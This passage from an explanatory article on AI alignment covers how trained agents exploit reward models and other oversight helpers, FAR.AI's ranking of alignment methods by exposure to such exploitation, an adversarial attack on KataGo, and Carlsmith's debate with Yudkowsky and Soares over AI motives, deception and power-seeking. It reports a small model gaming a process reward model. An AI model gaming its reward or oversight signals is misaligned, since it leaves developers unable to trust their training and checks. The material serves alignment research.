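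Maximising the lowest score from several reward models also favours familiar states if the models agree only on those. Keeping the agent's actions close to those of a trusted policy may make it less useful. More capable reward models might become accurate enough that even their highest-scoring states are good, but they would have to be reliable across all the states the agent could reach, not only those near the training data.

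### Which methods are most exposed?

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, ranks alignment methods by how exposed they are to this kind of exploitation. It describes a main system that acts in the world and a helper system, such as a reward model, that trains or checks the main system. The risk depends on whether the main system can exploit the helper and whether it has an incentive to.

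| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate between AI systems | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

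Scalable oversight uses AI systems to help people judge work that is too difficult to judge alone. It protects against inputs that would mislead only the person, but not against inputs that mislead both the person and the AI.

A system that imitates people is trained only to match their examples, so it gains nothing by finding an input that a helper overrates, but its abilities stop at around the human level. Iterated amplification is a proposal for exceeding that level by having an imitative model send questions to copies of itself. The model has an incentive to avoid questions that would make a copy fail, but it also has detailed information about its own weaknesses, and an error in one answer could spread to the answers that depend on it.

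Auditing tools look for problems in a finished system and don't provide a training signal. Developers can still end up optimising against these tools if they repeatedly change the training until one stops reporting problems.

The ratings are subjective, and experiments support some more than others. Plenty of evidence supports the high risk rating for training against a learned reward model. Even a small language model learned to get full marks from a process reward model without solving any problems, so exploiting a helper may take less ability than the word "exploit" suggests. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* likewise notes that the "adversary" may just be an ordinary training algorithm.

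The overall ranking assumes that helpers will remain exploitable as they become more capable. Research on Go provides some evidence for this. FAR.AI's researchers trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. The attacking program won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. More search made KataGo harder to exploit, but the attack could still succeed when the search visited up to 10 million positions.

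Exploitable helpers don't have to lead to disaster, and FAR.AI is most enthusiastic about methods that would still work when a helper fails. It considers the problem solved once nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if smaller errors remain. In 2023 it put the chance of this happening before AI transforms society at 20%, afterwards at 45% and never at 35%.

### How human-like must an AI system's motives be?

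In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith responds to Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue in their book that current training methods give AI systems a tangle of strange motives, and that a superintelligence with such motives would create a world with almost no value for people.

Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, accepts much of this. He agrees that if a system optimises the world extremely hard for slightly wrong long-term goals, the result may well be nearly worthless. He concludes that current methods are unsuitable for building what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign AI, one whose values are so good that people could let it shape the whole future without correction.

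But Carlsmith thinks developers should aim for systems that follow instructions safely. The motives that matter most for this are those that make a system refuse to deceive people, to resist shutdown or to seize power. These motives apply to actions, not to distant outcomes, and they can be very different from human motives as long as the system behaves safely on the dangerous inputs it meets. Carlsmith compares this with image classifiers. They make mistakes no person would make when someone alters a picture to fool them, but they can still be reliable enough for practical use, even on some unfamiliar pictures.

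How far the comparison holds depends on how hard the system searches for alternatives. Suppose it refuses 99.9% of harmful plans, and its errors are independent. The chance that it accepts at least one harmful plan is about 1% if it considers ten, but almost 100% if it considers 10,000. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, known as the nearest unblocked strategy, in which a system with some long-term goal finds the closest harmful plan that its other motives permit. Carlsmith also concedes that strange motives make it harder to predict what a system will do in new situations, and says it is extremely dangerous to rely on them in systems smarter than people.

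Carlsmith argues that people who treat a chatbot's strange behaviour as a sign that alignment is hard should also count the many unfamiliar situations in which chatbots behave well. That is fair for ordinary use, but this behaviour is weaker evidence about how a system would act when it first has a real opportunity to take control, because developers can't safely give it that opportunity as a test.

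Grace and Carlsmith treat alignment as a matter of degree. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, likewise ask when imperfect alignment is good enough to justify delegating a decision to an AI system. The answer can differ between tasks, since the same rare error may be nearly harmless in one and irreversible in another.

### Predictions that experiments can test

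One prediction in the argument about faces was that if developers stopped training a GAN's discriminator but kept training the generator against it, the generator would begin to produce strange, inhuman pictures. Normal training can correct the discriminator's errors as the generator finds them. Reinforcement learning is in a similar position when it continues without new human labels.

Training an image generator against a fixed reward model is close to this test. It often produces garish, repetitive pictures, which supports the prediction, although these reward models judge how attractive a picture is or how well it fits a caption, not whether it is real. Restraining the most suspicious pictures prevented much of the damage, so the drift isn't inevitable at the levels of optimisation tested.

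Another prediction was that the picture with the highest face score would look at least as odd as a DeepDream image. Results for other kinds of object partly support this. When Salvatore and colleagues searched for images that classifiers would label with high confidence, they mostly got noise-like images, even with the most robust classifiers. Direct Ascent Synthesis produced natural-looking pictures, but these did not necessarily have the highest scores.

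A third prediction was that a classifier-guided diffusion model trained on images of everything except faces would produce poor or nightmarish faces when guided towards them. The experiment with object counts gives a rough indication, because a strong penalty for departing from the original model made the generator worse at drawing larger numbers of objects than it had practised. But drawing one more object is a much smaller step than drawing a face for the first time.

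*Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts a 2018 disagreement between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano about whether training could remove the errors that a powerful search can find in a network. Yudkowsky expected networks trained by gradient descent to keep these "weird squiggles" with any realistic amount of computing power. Christiano's best guess was that classifying every altered image correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most images correctly, but that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

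The essay treats an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo as a clue in Christiano's favour. They trained image classifiers to withstand changes of length 1, 3 or 10, then used the gradient to find changes of length up to 30 that altered the classifiers' answers. Two typical photographs in the dataset are about 130 apart, so these changes were fairly small. People who saw the altered pictures for up to 0.8 seconds often changed their answers too, whereas random changes of length 30 had no effect on them. So at least some of the changes the search found altered what the pictures looked like to people, rather than exploiting errors peculiar to the classifiers.

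This evidence is encouraging, but it covers only small changes to photographs. A search can reach a wider range of pictures, and Reznik and colleagues found many disagreements between robust classifiers and people in that range.

A comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out a further difficulty in extending adversarial training to human values. With photographs, developers can assume that small changes don't change the correct answer. A superhuman planner could change almost anything about the world, so people would have to judge the results, and their judgments would be slow, expensive and sometimes wrong.
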